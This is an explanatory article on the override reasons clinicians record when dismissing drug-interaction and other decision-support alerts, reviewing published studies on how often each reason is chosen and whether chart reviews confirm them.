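# Override reasons: what clinicians record when they dismiss decision-support alerts

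## What an override reason is and why hospitals ask for one

An override reason is the explanation a clinician records for overriding an alert, which means going ahead with an order or action despite a software warning. Alerts come from clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians warnings or advice about a particular patient while they work, usually inside the electronic health record. An interruptive alert holds up the work until the clinician responds to it.

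Many alerts concern prescribing. A drug interaction alert, for instance, warns that two drugs ordered for one patient may affect each other harmfully. Clinicians override most of these alerts. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) reports an override rate of 91% at ten US sites. The override reason is often the only part of the log that helps explain why a clinician dismissed the alert. *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to any declined recommendation, including when a doctor skips a suggested screening test or a patient turns down advice in an app.

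Clinicians answer large numbers of these alerts in the middle of other work. PSNet's patient-safety primer *Alert Fatigue* (2019) uses the term for what happens when busy people see so many warnings, most of them clinically unimportant, that they stop responding properly even to the serious ones. It cites a study in which primary care clinicians at Veterans Affairs, the US health system for former soldiers, received more than 100 alerts a day. Prescribing alerts alone seem to come more slowly. Russ's *9 Factors that Influence Prescribers’ Response to Alerts at the Point-of-Care* reports 320 alerts in about 103 hours of observing 30 prescribers at one Veterans Affairs center, or roughly three an hour.

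### The path of one order

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, describe a system that 36 primary care practices tied to two Boston teaching hospitals used between 2009 and 2011. A prescriber enters a drug. The software compares it with the patient's list of active medications, using about 5,000 rules on which drugs interact. If a rule matches, an alert appears with the type of interaction, often a suggested course of action, and a link to a longer text about the pair. What the prescriber can do next depends on the level that a committee has approved for that interaction:

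- **Level 1, order blocked.** The interaction could kill. The prescriber has to discontinue the interacting drug before going on.
- **Level 2, reason required.** The interaction is likely to cause serious injury. The prescriber can cancel the order or override the alert, and an override needs a reason.
- **Level 3, information only.** The interaction is less serious. The warning appears without interrupting anything, and nobody has to answer it.

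Only the middle level produces override reasons, because clinicians have nothing to override at Level 1 and nothing to answer at Level 3. The reasons collected from such a system therefore cover only the drug pairs that somebody assigned to the middle level.

At Level 2, the Boston prescriber chose from five options: they would monitor the patient, they would adjust the dose, the patient had already tolerated the two drugs together, no reasonable alternative existed, or "Other". The first four are coded reasons, which are chosen from a fixed list. "Other" came with a field for a free-text reason, which clinicians typed in their own words. The same screen let the prescriber order follow-up blood tests where the interaction called for them, before the prescription went ahead.

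Three severity levels are common, but they are not an official standard. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions*, an expert panel's paper, found no clear consensus in the literature on what to call the severity classes, and Veterans Affairs uses two, "critical" and "significant". What happens to an order differs greatly by level. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that one specialty hospital stopped 97% of prescriptions at its mandatory level, 54% at its warning level and 1% at its reminder level. Some of that gap presumably reflects the prescriptions themselves, since the hospital kept its mandatory level for the worst ones.

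A reason is mandatory if the software requires it before the order can proceed, as at Level 2 in Boston. Many hospitals make the reason optional, as did eight of the ten sites that Wright and colleagues studied. Both arrangements differ from a hard stop, an alert that the clinician cannot override even by giving a reason. Hard stops are rare, even for severe interactions.

Requiring a reason does not guarantee that prescribers will give one for each alert. Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues (2007), in *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, studied six Veterans Affairs medical centers where prescribers had to type a reason for overriding a critical alert rather than choose one from a menu. The software accepted a press of the space bar or the enter key, so a prescriber could meet the requirement with an empty field. It also prompted for a comment only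 once per prescribing session and then copied that comment to every alert in the session, whatever its severity. A comment about one pair of drugs could therefore be attached to an alert about another pair.

A single decision can also trigger the same alert several times. Russ describes an ordering process in which alerts appear when the prescriber selects a drug and again at signing. One nurse practitioner ordered niacin and then pravastatin, two cholesterol drugs, for the same patient and saw the same warning four times within ten minutes. Counting alerts in the log would give four events for one clinical decision.

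### What the system stores

Once the clinician has answered, the software writes a small record. CDS Hooks, for example, is a published standard for connecting outside decision-support services to a hospital's record software, maintained by HL7, a standards organization for health data. When a clinician overrides a service's warning, the hospital's software can send the service a message that identifies the warning, gives the outcome as "overridden", and adds a time stamp. The message includes the code for the reason if the clinician picked one from the list, and it can also include any comment the clinician typed.

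When a clinician dismisses the warning without explanation, the hospital's software reports an override with no reason attached. Under the standard, the software sends no message if the clinician never touches the warning. A missing reason may therefore mean that the clinician declined to explain or never had the chance, and a service that relies on these messages will not learn about warnings left on the screen.

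CDS Hooks specifies where a reason code goes but does not provide a list of codes. Hospitals and vendors write their own, which is why Boxwala and colleagues found "Inaccurate allergy" in one US health system and "Allergy is erroneous" in another. They propose sorting reasons into 28 kinds, but as of June 2025 nobody had piloted the proposal in a working clinic. The proposal also has a trade-off that they admit they cannot resolve. A clinician might choose "Contraindication: Gastrointestinal bleeding" on the screen, but an analyst who later studies the overrides would get only the general code for a contraindication, without the more informative detail about bleeding.

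### Four purposes

Why collect any of this? Wright and colleagues remark that little literature addresses the question, and then list four common purposes.

Asking for an override reason serves four purposes. The first is documentation. A reason recorded at the time shows that the prescriber knew of the risk and had grounds for accepting it, which might matter if the patient is harmed or somebody alleges malpractice. The second is communication, mainly with the pharmacist, who checks the order before dispensing the drug. A good reason may save the pharmacist a phone call. The third is pressure, because a prescriber who has to justify an override may think again. The fourth is maintenance. If clinicians keep overriding the same alert for the same reason, the people who run the software can fix it or switch it off. Boxwala and colleagues imagine a hospital where prescribers of high-dose opioids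 after surgery keep choosing "Benefits outweigh risks". The hospital might respond by raising the alert's threshold for short-term surgical pain and giving clinicians more guidance.

These purposes place different requirements on the same field. Uniform codes are best for maintenance because somebody has to count them, while a pharmacist needs particulars about the patient. The pressure of having to give a reason, if it has any effect, could work even if the software discarded the answer. Grizzle and colleagues encountered this conflict when they rated typed reasons for their usefulness to pharmacists. They counted a reason as useful only if the prescriber had shown awareness of the interaction and mentioned some step to reduce the harm. A note that the patient "has been taking" the two drugs did not qualify, since the pharmacist would still have to call and ask how the patient had fared.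 The same note might still be useful for maintenance, as a sign that the alert fires too often on refills.

Wright and colleagues did not measure whether override reasons achieve any of these four goals. They say they have no outcome data on which reasons serve the goals or on whether an alert is the best place to pursue them. Boxwala and colleagues suggest that developers leave the question out of alerts where the answers have no compelling use. A few of the experts they interviewed speculated, plausibly, that clinicians choose a reason more thoughtfully when they expect somebody to act on the data, and pick the first option when they think it disappears into a "black box".

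### Who sees the answer

Wright and colleagues found that other users of the record often cannot see override reasons, though a prescriber might reasonably assume they can. They also found that the reasons rarely reach outpatient pharmacies, so the pharmacist who fills a clinic's prescription may never see the reason entered there. Veterans Affairs was an exception in the period Grizzle and colleagues studied, because its software sent the order and the typed reason together to its own pharmacy.

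In *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems*, Marcilly, Ammenwerth and colleagues (2018) matched published advice on building alerts to flaws that researchers had reported in real systems. One principle is that nurses and pharmacists should see the prescriber's override reason. The corresponding flaw was that one system showed these reasons to no one. In another system, physicians could not find out whether pharmacists read their reasons or found them helpful.

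The gap matters most when the prescriber overrides an alert because someone else is expected to deal with the problem. Some hospitals offer "Defer to pharmacist" or "Defer to primary physician" as coded reasons, but picking one does not necessarily notify that person. The prescriber may believe a colleague is handling a problem that the colleague has not heard about.

The people with the most dependable access to override reasons are probably those furthest from the patient. Each of the ten sites in the study by Wright and colleagues could pull its coded reasons from a data warehouse and count them. Typed reasons are harder to share. The researchers did not collect them, partly because their earlier work had found protected health information, and sometimes even passwords, in such fields. Patients may also read the reasons as they gain access to more of their own records, so Boxwala and colleagues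 want every option to be worded respectfully and without judging the patient.

### Five questions about one override

Researchers ask several different questions about override reasons, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. A hypothetical clinical order helps to distinguish the questions.

A family doctor prescribes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to a man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. An alert appears because the antibiotic can strengthen warfarin's effect, which raises the risk of bleeding. Doctors monitor that risk with a blood test called the INR, which rises as clotting slows. The doctor overrides the alert, picks "Other" as the reason, and types: "Took both last year without trouble. Will check INR Friday."

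1. **Did she give a reason?** Yes. The log alone settles this one, provided that somebody has decided whether a stray space counts.
2. **Is the reason true?** Here someone has to read the chart. Suppose it shows that the man did take the antibiotic last year, but started warfarin only afterwards. Then he never took both, and the reason is false.
3. **Did she do what she promised?** Suppose the laboratory has an INR result from that Friday. Then yes.
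4. **Was the override clinically right?** Reviewers would look at the infection, the alternatives and the bleeding risk. With an early INR check in place they might well approve.
5. **Did she think about it?** Nothing so far says. She may have weighed the risk with care and misremembered the dates, or she may type that same sentence for every patient on warfarin.

If the man really had taken both drugs last year, but his INR was already dangerously high on the morning of the visit, the reason would be true but the override would be wrong. Wright and colleagues point out that past tolerance is useful evidence, but it does not guarantee that the drugs are safe today. If instead the Friday test never happens, the decision to prescribe may still have been sound when the doctor made it, but the patient has lost the protection that made it sound. In most systems, "will monitor" only records an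 intention, and the doctor has to remember to order the test separately.

A patient's chart can't always confirm an override reason, because it may omit drugs that another clinic prescribed. If a clinician's reason is that the patient took the same drug combination last year, and a reviewer finds no record of it, the reason is unconfirmed but may still be true.

In Boston, Slight and colleagues first judged whether each override was acceptable, based largely on the drug pair and the evidence about it. For the acceptable overrides, they then read the charts to see whether the promised test or dose change had happened and whether claims that the patient had tolerated the drugs before were true. Many of these overrides failed the chart check.

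The fifth question is the hardest to answer from the answers to the others. A doctor who leaves the reason blank may have thought for several minutes, phoned a pharmacist and written the plan in her visit note, where colleagues can find it. Grizzle and colleagues suggest something similar as one explanation for the missing reasons at Veterans Affairs. *Alert override as a habitual behavior* (2017), on the other hand, argues that clinicians who face many alerts come to override them with little conscious intention. Such an override can still come with a reason, if the clinician picks one out of habit. It will often be clinically right as well, because most alerts do not matter much.

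## Which reasons clinicians select: counts from hospital logs

Any hospital that offers coded reasons can count how often clinicians pick each one. Wright and colleagues collected these counts for all of 2016 from ten US sites. Five sites used record software from Epic, three from Cerner and two from Allscripts. Each site reported only totals: how many drug interaction alerts appeared, how many of them clinicians overrode, and how often clinicians chose each reason on the list. Several sites would take part only on this condition. The researchers therefore could not tell which drugs had triggered the alerts or follow individual prescribers across alerts.

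In that year the ten systems showed 3,096,348 interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode 2,825,785 of them and gave a coded reason for 2,010,806 of those overrides, or 71%.

### Twelve kinds of reason

The shortest lists had three options and the longest had 100. The paper gives a total of 177 unique reasons, but that figure is the sum of the ten lists, so it counts some wordings more than once, such as "Benefit outweighs risk", which three sites offered. Without the repeats, about 163 wordings remain, and some differ only trivially, like "Benefit outweighs the risk" and "Benefits outweigh risks".

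To compare the lists, the researchers used a card sort. They treated each option as a card, grouped cards with similar meanings into piles without setting categories beforehand, and revised the piles over several rounds. When they could not tell what an option meant, they asked the site that used it. They ended up with twelve categories.

| Category | One option from the lists | Times chosen | Share of reasons given | Sites offering it |
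|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | "Will monitor patient for interaction" | 795,990 | 39.6% | 5 |
| Not clinically significant | "This alert is NOT useful" | 411,782 | 20.5% | 9 |
| Benefit outweighs risk | "No good alternative" | 365,734 | 18.2% | 9 |
| Patient tolerated previously | "Patient tolerated before" | 117,923 | 5.9% | 5 |
| Dose adjusted | "Dosage appropriately adjusted" | 101,593 | 5.1% | 3 |
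| Not related to drug interactions | "Patient is NOT Pregnant" | 84,911 | 4.2% | 7 |
| Alert is not the recipient's responsibility | "Defer to primary physician" | 52,886 | 2.6% | 4 |
| Not ordering a medication | "Entering an historical medication" | 51,570 | 2.6% | 2 |
| Agreement, though alert was overridden | "Order this agent, will stop other drug" | 11,969 | 0.6% | 3 |
| See comments | "Other (free text)" | 8,387 | 0.4% | 3 |
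| Order is urgent | "Emergency" | 5,220 | 0.3% | 4 |
| Error in data | "Data error" | 2,841 | 0.1% | 2 |

Some of the override reasons could have been categorized differently. The researchers put "Clinical Judgement" and "Reason Reviewed" under "Not clinically significant", though a prescriber could choose either one for an interaction she took very seriously. They counted "Current Therapy" as a claim that the patient had tolerated the drugs, but a patient can be taking a drug and doing badly on it. The paper gives counts only by category, so a reader who would categorize a reason differently can't work out how much that would change the totals.

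### What the totals hide

The paper numbers the sites in shuffled order to keep them anonymous. Here they are, ordered by how often clinicians gave a reason.

| Site | Overrides | Overrides with a coded reason | Share with a reason | Options on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (reason mandatory) | 1,335,764 | 1,335,764 | 100% | 16 |
| 9 (reason mandatory) | 186,180 | 186,180 | 100% | 21 |
| 10 | 93,610 | 77,213 | 82% | 3 |
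| 8 | 141,827 | 114,740 | 81% | 9 |
| 1 | 495,350 | 220,399 | 44% | 7 |
| 5 | 96,775 | 25,692 | 27% | 6 |
| 4 | 56,532 | 10,329 | 18% | 6 |
| 3 | 24,089 | 3,979 | 17% | 6 |
| 2 | 122,455 | 14,718 | 12% | 100 |
| 7 | 273,203 | 21,792 | 8% | 3 |

Site 6 supplied about two thirds of all the reasons. It had by far the most overrides (47%) and required a reason for each one. Sites 6 and 9, the two sites that required reasons, together supplied 76% of the reasons.

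The overall figure of 71% is therefore a poor guide to what clinicians do when they have a choice. At the eight sites where the reason was optional, they gave one for 488,862 of 1,303,841 overrides, or 37%. That figure depends heavily on Sites 1, 8 and 10, which produced 84% of the optional reasons. At the other five, clinicians skipped the question at least 73% of the time.

List length alone doesn't explain how often clinicians gave a reason. The site with 100 options got few answers, but the two sites with only three options had response rates of 8% and 82%, nearly the whole range of the study. Screen layout or local custom may also matter. Wright and colleagues had no data on how many reasons the screen displayed or whether clinicians had to scroll, so they couldn't determine the cause.

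The study's best-known figure, 78%, is the share of reasons given that fell into three categories: "Will monitor or take precautions", "Not clinically significant" and "Benefit outweighs risk". The abstract incorrectly gives it as a share of all overrides. Those categories accounted for about 56% of all overrides, because 29% of overrides had no coded reason. Some of those may have had a typed reason, which the study did not collect.

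The ranking may largely reflect Site 6. The monitoring category came out far ahead of the rest, although only five of the ten sites offered any option in it. Even if every reason from the other nine sites had been a promise to monitor, Site 6 would still have had to supply about 121,000 more to reach the category's total. Site 6 must therefore have had a monitoring option on its list, and it probably contributed far more than that minimum. The paper does not break the categories down by site, so it is unclear whether American prescribers in general favor "will monitor" or whether the result comes mainly from one large organization that requires an answer and offers that one.

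### Menus without clinical reasons

A list of options can also leave out clinical reasons altogether. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) counted the medication alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, from June 2015 to December 2017. Physicians overrode 4,231,743 of 4,446,730 alerts, or 95%. Unlike the ten-site study, this one covered every type of medication alert, and about 80% of the alerts warned that a patient was getting the same drug twice. Ordinary dosing could set off several of these, such as when a physician made up a 9-milligram dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths.

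The software required physicians to choose from a menu when they overrode an alert. They chose "No Overridden Reason Selected" for 37.7% of overrides and "Physician Approved Override", which only restates that a physician overrode the alert, for about 43%. So roughly four out of five overrides in the log have no recorded explanation of why the physician dismissed the alert.

The remaining options included "Physician Clinical Judgement", "Physician Addressed" and "Consulted Physician, OK Received". Apart from "Other", they recorded that somebody had dealt with the alert, and sometimes who, but not why. The menu had no options for monitoring, dose, past tolerance or the lack of an alternative, so a physician with a clinical reason like these could record it only by typing.

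Clinicians typed an entry for only about 0.3% of the overrides in the hospitals' log, or 13,461 in all. Alsaidan and colleagues classed 68% of these entries as meaningless because they were a single letter, a repeated letter such as "CCCC", or a string such as "Gjgfh". They report 9,158 meaningless entries and 4,376 meaningful ones, which add up to 73 more than the total, but the discrepancy is too small to change the 68%.

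Some of the meaningful entries only cited authority, such as "allowed by doctor". Others gave a reason. One said that the patient was struggling with refills that fell due at different times, so all the prescriptions were given that day. At most, about one override in a thousand included an intelligible explanation in the physician's own words.

Most of the overrides may have been sound. Two clinical pharmacists read the records behind 307 of them and judged 244 appropriate. The sample included similar numbers from most alert types, so the result does not give a rate for the hospitals as a whole, but it shows that defensible overrides are often logged with uninformative reasons. Alsaidan and colleagues recommend removing "No Overridden Reason Selected" from the menu. The log would then look complete, but physicians in a hurry could select "Physician Approved Override" instead.

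The reasons logged at a hospital in Medina, also in Saudi Arabia, were very different from those in Riyadh. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 6,551 overrides of interaction alerts there in 2020. The most common reason physicians gave was "Will monitor as recommended", at 33%, followed by "Will adjust the dose as recommended", at 27%. The Riyadh menu had no option for monitoring, so the difference between the logs doesn't mean that physicians in Riyadh failed to monitor their patients.

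Pharmacists also record reasons for overriding the alerts they see when they check a prescription before dispensing it, a step called drug utilization review. In the last three months of 2024, 73 pharmacists at nine outpatient pharmacies of one US health system overrode 93,010 of these alerts. Their software offered four buttons. They chose "Clinician Reviewed" 89% of the time, "Dose Appropriate" 10%, and "Benefit Outweighs Risk" and "Inaccurate Warning" less than 1% combined.

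Pharmacists may have chosen "Clinician Reviewed" partly because it was the first button in the row. It was also vague enough to be accurate in nearly every case, whether the pharmacist had phoned the prescriber or only glanced at the screen. Pharmacists could add a comment, but they wrote only 78 for the 6,923 overrides that concerned severe or contraindicated drug interactions, about 1%. They pressed "Inaccurate Warning" 48 times in three months, even though the system raised duplicate-therapy alerts for expired prescriptions that patients might have already stopped taking.

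### The commonest reasons across studies

Literature reviews only partly even out the quirks of individual menus. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that the most common reasons were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before". In the ten-site counts, however, past tolerance was a distant fourth, at 6% of reasons.

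The two results need not conflict. Poly and colleagues list the studies in which each reason appears, but not how many times clinicians chose it. A reason can therefore rank high because many studies' menus offered it. Many of those menus may also have been closely related, since 16 of the 23 studies share a co-author, David Bates. One of the 16 is the Boston study by Slight and colleagues, where monitoring and past tolerance were two of the five options. Bates also co-authored seven of the nine studies that report "will monitor as recommended" for interaction alerts.

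The review is more useful for showing how reasons vary with the type of alert. Clinicians who override a duplicate-drug alert may say that the patient is switching from one drug to the other or needs two strengths of the same drug. For pregnancy alerts, the reasons include "Patient is not of child-bearing potential". When the software suggests a cheaper or preferred substitute, clinicians cite insurance rules or the patient's preference. A ranking that pools all these alerts therefore gives little information about any one type.

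*Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review by Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, covers only interaction alerts. It includes 34 studies with override rates, but only 18 of those gave reasons. The most common reasons were that the benefit outweighed the risk, that the clinician would monitor the patient, alert fatigue, and that the patient had already tolerated the combination. Researchers in some of the studies probably offered alert fatigue as their own explanation, since the 177 options in the ten-site study don't include it and a hospital seems unlikely to list it. If so, the review mixes reasons clinicians recorded with reasons researchers inferred. The two reviews also draw on many of the same studies, so their agreement about monitoring and tolerance is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

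Clinicians also promise later action when they override alerts other than prescribing warnings. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports on an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times, and in 89% of those overrides they said that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart, discuss the matter with the patient or order a different dose. But every override reason on the menu except "Other" was a promise, so a clinician who simply disagreed with the recommendation had to choose "Other", type a comment or promise something. Checking whether clinicians keep such promises would require the patients' charts.

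### A common set of categories

Comparisons would be easier if everyone sorted reasons the same way. *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2024) sets out a shared scheme, drawn up for the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US federal agency. "PC CDS" stands for patient-centered clinical decision support, which includes tools that patients use themselves.

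The team collected override reasons from 30 published articles and got 150 more from six organizations: three health systems, two developers of decision-support tools and one vendor of electronic records. It grouped the reasons by theme into draft categories and interviewed four experts about the draft. Meanwhile, eight team members sorted the collected reasons into the categories to see whether they fitted. After another round of interviews, with six people, the team tried the categories on typed reasons from a recent study and adjusted the wording where members had coded the same reason differently.

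The result has six broad groups. A person may decline a recommendation because:

- it does not apply to the patient;
- it arrived at the wrong time or went to the wrong person;
- the evidence behind it is doubtful or out of date;
- its likely effect on the patient's health is a concern;
- it conflicts with what the patient wants or values;
- it is impractical, for instance because of cost.

The 2024 version divides these groups into 27 narrower categories, and the 2025 version has 28. Among other changes, the team moved contraindications from the first group to the fourth and added a category for patients who prefer another treatment.

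The scheme is for analysts, so a hospital could keep its own menu and translate each option into one of the categories afterwards. But translating takes the same kind of judgment as the card sort, and the results can differ. Boxwala and colleagues use "Low risk" as an example of benefit outweighing risk, while Wright and colleagues had filed an option with that wording under "Not clinically significant". Two analysts could therefore report different leading reasons from the same hospital's log.

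The 2024 scheme has a single category for steps that reduce the risk, which covers both "Follow-up action(s) taken" and "Will monitor". A completed action and an intention therefore get the same code, which seems unfortunate for anyone who wants to know what clinicians did. The sample wordings that Boxwala and colleagues published in 2025 are better on this point. For the same category, they suggest "Ordered ____", with the name of the test filled in, and "Followup scheduled". Both describe completed actions.

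The patient's side of the scheme has less evidence behind it. All the decision-support articles the team found were about tools for clinicians. Typical entries about patients were "Patient refused" and "Patient preference", which don't give the patient's reason. The team therefore also used interviews and research on why people do not follow medical advice. It found no example in any working system for two of the categories, technical problems and physical or psychological barriers.

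Adoption of the categories was still only a proposal in June 2025, and the team acknowledged in 2024 that it had not formally validated them. When the team compared them with a standard set of codes for why clinicians had not carried out an action, most had no equivalent. Boxwala and colleagues suggest registering the new codes with HL7 first, because that takes less time and effort, and proposing them for SNOMED CT, a widely used clinical vocabulary, once health systems have tested them.

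### Answers that do not fit the alert

Researchers can identify some wrong answers from the logs alone, without the patient's chart. In the ten-site study, 89 of the 177 options were unrelated to drug interactions. Clinicians facing an interaction alert could answer that the patient had Barrett's esophagus, that the insurance information was incorrect, or that there were "New active cases in same unit". Many sites used one list for every kind of medication alert. Some said their software allowed only one list, and others had never set up separate lists.

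Clinicians chose these irrelevant options 84,911 times, about 4% of all the reasons they gave. This is best read as a minimum estimate of careless answers, because three of the ten sites had no irrelevant options on their lists, and at the other seven a prescriber who clicked at random would often have hit something plausible. Wright and colleagues suspect that many users pick the top item, or any item, to get on with the order. A careless click on "Benefit outweighs risk" is logged the same way as a considered one.

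The minimum may be slightly too high, because a few of the options in this category could make sense. For example, "Will cancel the NSAID" would be a reasonable answer to a warning about combining an NSAID (a painkiller such as ibuprofen) with a blood thinner. Without counts for each option, such cases can't be excluded.

Subtraction gives a similar result for Riyadh. Physicians there chose "Physician Reviewed Drug Interaction" 329,606 times but overrode only 310,096 interaction alerts. They must have given at least 19,510 of those answers, about 6%, to alerts about something else, such as a duplicate drug or a dose. The true number is probably higher, since physicians presumably answered some of the interaction alerts with other options. The US pharmacists chose "Dose Appropriate" 9,323 times, though only 1,779 of the alerts they overrode were about doses. This mismatch is harder to interpret,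 because a pharmacist might reasonably give that answer to a duplicate alert when two prescriptions add up to the intended dose.

Recent data from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, one of the ten sites in the 2016 study, suggest that most of the reasons prescribers select can be a poor fit for the alert. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 drug allergy alerts from 2023, of which prescribers overrode 98.9%. The most common reason, at 42.8%, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", which reads like an answer to a drug interaction alert. The second, at 29.1%, was "Chart Review: No action", which seems not to match the act of ordering a drug. Prescribers chose "Allergy information not correct" only 469 times.

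In informal conversations, physicians at the hospital told Masud and colleagues that they see so many false alarms that they know when one is coming, and they pick a meaningless reason such as the default. Some prescribers may instead use "interaction" loosely, to cover a reaction between a drug and a patient, but the physicians' explanation is simpler. Many prescribers might otherwise have cited past tolerance, since the patient had received the same drug before in 70% of the alerts, but it is not among the nine reasons that the paper lists.

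All these checks work only when the recorded reason visibly contradicts the alert, so they can't verify "will monitor", the largest category in the ten-site study. The sites' totals would be the same whether every prescriber who chose it went on to order the right test or none did. The totals also don't show whether prescribers were right when they said a patient had tolerated the drugs before.

Totals also can't separate habit from judgment. When pharmacists choose the same reason for 89% of alerts, they may be clicking without reading, or they may be reading each alert and finding that the vaguest reason fits nearly all of them. A log that kept each person's answers in order would help a little, because a prescriber who gave the same reason for 200 different alerts in a row would seem to be acting from habit. But if most of those alerts were about trivial interactions, "Not clinically significant"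 might have been the right answer almost every time.

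## Whether the selected reason is true: comparisons with the patient chart

Checking whether a recorded reason is true requires a chart review, in which a pharmacist or physician searches the patient's notes, test results and medication lists for evidence, usually long after the override. These reviews are slow, so most of the studies cover only a few hundred overrides at a single health system.

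### What reviewers look for

To check whether anyone followed through on "will monitor," a reviewer needs to know which test the prescriber meant and when it was due. The reason seldom includes either, so researchers have to set the deadlines themselves and then look for evidence that somebody did the monitoring. That evidence can be misleading because patients on warfarin, for example, have regular INR tests anyway, and a reviewer may find a test that the clinic would have ordered without any alert.

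"Patient has already tolerated combination" means that the patient previously took both drugs together and came to no harm. A medication list can confirm that the patient had both drugs, but harm is in the chart only if somebody noticed it and wrote it down. Reviewers therefore tend to settle for evidence that the patient took the drugs.

A clinician who selects "Inaccurate warning" is making a claim about the alert. A reviewer can check that claim against the facts, such as whether the patient really has the allergy or whether the dose is too high for the patient's weight. Deciding what "inaccurate" means is difficult, because software can apply its rule correctly and still produce a warning that is useless for that patient.

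"Benefit outweighs risk" is a value judgment, which a chart can rarely refute. A reviewer might find that the patient never had the condition the drug treats, or that nobody had tried an obvious safer drug. Otherwise, a reviewer who disagrees is only giving a second opinion. "No reasonable alternatives" is a little easier to test, but the rule that Slight and colleagues set for it shows how a test can drift away from the claim. They accepted the reason if no other drug in the same class was safer, or if the prescriber had monitored the patient or adjusted the dose properly. Good monitoring says nothing about whether an alternative existed. (Little depends on this, since prescribers gave that reason alone only twice in the sample.)

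Some reasons, such as "Physician Approved Override", contain nothing that could be checked against a patient's chart. That reason was the most common answer in the Riyadh hospitals that Alsaidan and colleagues studied.

### Promises to monitor or adjust the dose

Slight and colleagues carried out the most detailed test of override reasons in the Boston clinics. They began with all 14,966 overrides of Level 2 alerts from 2009 to 2011. Among prescribers who had received at least 20 interaction alerts, they selected the 62 with the highest override rates. They then drew eight overrides at random from each prescriber, which gave 496 overrides for 438 patients.

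A physician and a pharmacist then screened the sample, mostly by drug pair. They rejected combinations that put patients at risk of serious harm, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure, a dangerous heart rhythm or serotonin syndrome (a toxic reaction to too much serotonin). They judged 338 overrides appropriate (68%) and 158 inappropriate.

The screen passed an override to chart review, and counted it among the 338, if the prescriber had chosen "Patient has already tolerated combination", "No reasonable alternatives" or "Other". Two doctors who overrode the same alert for the same drug pair could therefore get different verdicts if they picked different reasons. The published counts suggest that all 158 rejected overrides came from prescribers who had promised to monitor, promised to adjust the dose or given more than one reason. Those groups made up 318 of the 496 overrides, and only about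 half of them passed, so the 68% depends partly on which reasons prescribers selected.

For the remaining 338 overrides, a pharmacist read the chart from the date of the alert onward. A physician independently read 80 of the same charts, and the two agreed well, with a kappa of 0.84 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement).

The reviewers counted a promise to monitor as kept if someone ordered the right test in time. The deadline was three days for methotrexate levels, one week for tacrolimus, two weeks for digoxin, three weeks for an INR, and 12 weeks for lithium or for creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle. They counted a promise to adjust the dose as kept if the prescriber followed the alert's recommendation. If the alert recommended no particular dose, they accepted suitable monitoring, with a dose change during treatment if needed.

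The table gives the results by reason. The figures in the row above the total come from subtraction because the paper does not report them separately.

| Reason selected | Times chosen | Charts reviewed | Confirmed by the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 218 | 121 | 43 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 84 | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 78 | 63 (81%) |
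| Other, with nothing typed | 80 | 80 | 70 (88%) had a possible reason in the notes |
| Other with typed text, no alternatives, or several reasons | 36 | 24 | 17 (71%) |
| **Total** | **496** | **338** | **214 (63%)** |

Slight and colleagues are generous in describing the total as the share of cases in which the prescriber carried out the intended action, because the 214 include cases where the prescriber had not promised to do anything. These were patients who had taken both drugs before, and most or all of the blank answers for which a reviewer found some explanation in the notes. Among the 156 overrides where the prescriber promised monitoring or a dose change, the reviewers found follow-through in 64, or 41%.

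Monitoring had the lowest rate, at 36%, even though prescribers could order the blood tests from the alert screen. Nobody checked the other 97 promises to monitor, because those overrides had already failed the screening. Those overrides presumably involved the more dangerous drug pairs, so follow-through would, if anything, have mattered more for those patients.

The 36% figure could be too generous to prescribers or too harsh. Some deadlines were so lenient that a doctor who gave a week of antibiotics to a patient on warfarin could pass by ordering an INR after the course had finished. Routine tests that happened to fall within the deadline would also have counted. Other features of the method could have made prescribers look worse than they were. Patients may have had tests outside the Boston network, as Slight and colleagues acknowledge. A fifth of the alerts involved simvastatin, a cholesterol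 drug that can damage muscle when combined with certain others. A doctor who told such a patient to call if their muscles hurt might have thought of that as monitoring, but a reviewer looking for a creatine kinase test would have counted the patient as unmonitored. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell which errors are larger.

The reviewers confirmed the reasons of staff physicians (67 of 143) less often than those of nurses (49 of 59) or medical assistants (33 of 34). This does not show that staff physicians break more promises, because the figures combine promises with every other kind of reason, and the paper does not report which reasons each group selected. For example, medical assistants who mostly clicked "Other" and typed nothing could have had a high confirmation rate without keeping any promises.

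### Frequent overriders and everyone else

Slight and colleagues chose these 62 prescribers from the 1,718 who worked in the clinics because they overrode the most. Each contributed eight overrides, whether they had made 20 or several hundred, so the results don't describe the typical prescriber or the typical override. People who override nearly everything might be more careless about what they promise. They might also have many long-standing patients whose refills set off the same pointless alert each time, and then their reasons could be better than average.

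Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, studied a different alert in the same clinics over the same three years. The alert warned that a drug or dose might be unsuitable for a patient with poor kidney function. They sampled overrides from 25 prescribers with high override rates and 10 with lower rates. Reviewers judged 28% of the overrides appropriate in the high group and 32% in the low group.

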